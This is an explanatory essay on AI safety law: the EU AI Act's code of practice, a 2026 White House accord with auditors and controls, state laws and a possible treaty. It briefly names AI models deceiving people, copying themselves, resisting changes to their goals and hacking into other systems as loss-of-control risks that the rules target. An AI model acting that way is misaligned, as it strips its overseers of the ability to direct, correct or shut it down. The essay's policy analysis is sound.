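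Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

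A signatory must therefore assess loss of control even if its executives consider the idea far-fetched. It must also decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within that level. This is close to the Seoul promise to stop, but a regulator can examine the company's reasoning.

Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it meets the same legal duties in another way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

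### The White House Accord

American federal policy relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in Seoul, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

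- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently
- **A committee of independent directors** to oversee the work and receive the reports

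The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

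If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But Illinois law sets criteria for an auditor's independence, and the state can enforce the audit requirement. Under the accord, a company that hired a friendly auditor and ignored the findings would break no law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

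Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus used much blunter language, warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks to investors. Governments have kept the word "existential" out of their declarations, but it appears in this prospectus, which was written partly to protect the company from lawsuits. The disclosure does not oblige Anthropic to reduce these risks, but it would make it difficult for the company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen them.

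### How much of the law comes from the summits

The best-documented link runs from the Bletchley Declaration to the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "international approaches" that had drawn attention to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Several of the recital's other examples of risks, including models that copy themselves, closely follow the code of conduct the G7 agreed in October 2023 under its Hiroshima process.

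Article 56 of the EU AI Act instructs the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it helps to draw up codes of practice, and the 2025 code covers loss of control. A recital creates no duty by itself, although judges use recitals to interpret a law. The EU had wanted attention to loss of control before the summit and might have covered it anyway. Still, the mild phrase that replaced Britain's warning about AI systems seeking influence entered European law, where it was more useful than a stronger phrase that some governments had refused to sign.

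The evidence that the summits influenced California's law is indirect. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature mentions no summit. It credits a Californian expert group and observes that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The Seoul commitments helped to spread those frameworks, so they probably made the law easier to write and harder for the industry to oppose. They did not start the practice, since Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Californian legislators were also already debating a stricter bill, SB 1047, three months before the Seoul summit, though the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

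New York and Illinois mostly borrowed from California. Legislators evidently find it easier to copy an existing legal text than to turn a declaration into law. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a long sentence from SB 53 about "collective safety", changing only the conjunction. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would consider some developers compliant if they agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act.

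Other connections show only that one document followed another. California used the word "catastrophic" after Bletchley, but the statute does not trace the word to the declaration. The White House Accord came eight days after the Call for Control, and both ask for independent evaluators. But Trump had rejected international governance of AI that same week, and Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

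In the two more plausible cases, a description of how AI might fail and a practice that companies could follow either became part of the law or helped bring it about. Neither depended on which adjective described the severity of the risk. This is limited evidence, because legislators do not always record their sources, and a declaration might also influence them by making a subject respectable.

### What a treaty could add

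A treaty could provide the conditions companies now say they need for a pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all backed the option of a pause, but only if their rivals, including those in China, stop too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the terms would have to be identical and verifiable, yet the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Neither California nor any single company can settle those questions for all the competing companies.

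It would also cover cases that the present laws do not. DeepSeek and Z.ai could avoid American state laws by staying out of those states' markets, and California's SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove its duties without replacing them.

Some existing commitments and laws could help apply numerical limits set by a treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a level of capability at which training must stop. The American companies that signed in Seoul have promised to align their thresholds with such agreements. Once a company wrote the agreed level into its framework, California could fine it for training past that level. The state's technology department must also consider thresholds in international standards when it advises each year on which models the law should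 cover. Even a non-binding agreement might have some effect this way if it were precise enough to copy.

A company could still avoid halting, because the Seoul promise is voluntary and the company may rewrite its framework. To prevent that, the parties to a treaty would have to pass laws requiring a halt and let inspectors check that rivals had halted too. Even a binding treaty can be vague. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding but leaves each country considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. In the United States, a treaty needs the president's support and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.
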